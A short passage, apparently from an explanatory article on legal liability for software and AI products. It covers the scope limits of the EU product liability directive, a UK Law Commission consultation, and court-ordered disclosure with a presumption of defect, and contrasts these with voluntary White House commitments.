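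Where the directive doesn't apply, much still depends on contracts. Businesses can't claim under it, as Legal 500 notes in *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026), and it doesn't cover people whose only loss is financial. Britain's Law Commission has proposed bringing software under the UK's product liability rules, but its consultation runs until January 2027 and any new law would come later.

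Under the directive, a court can also order a developer to disclose what it knows once an injured person has presented enough evidence to make a claim plausible. If the developer doesn't comply, the court will presume that the product was defective unless the developer can prove otherwise. By contrast, a company that published nothing about its White House commitments risked only a low score.
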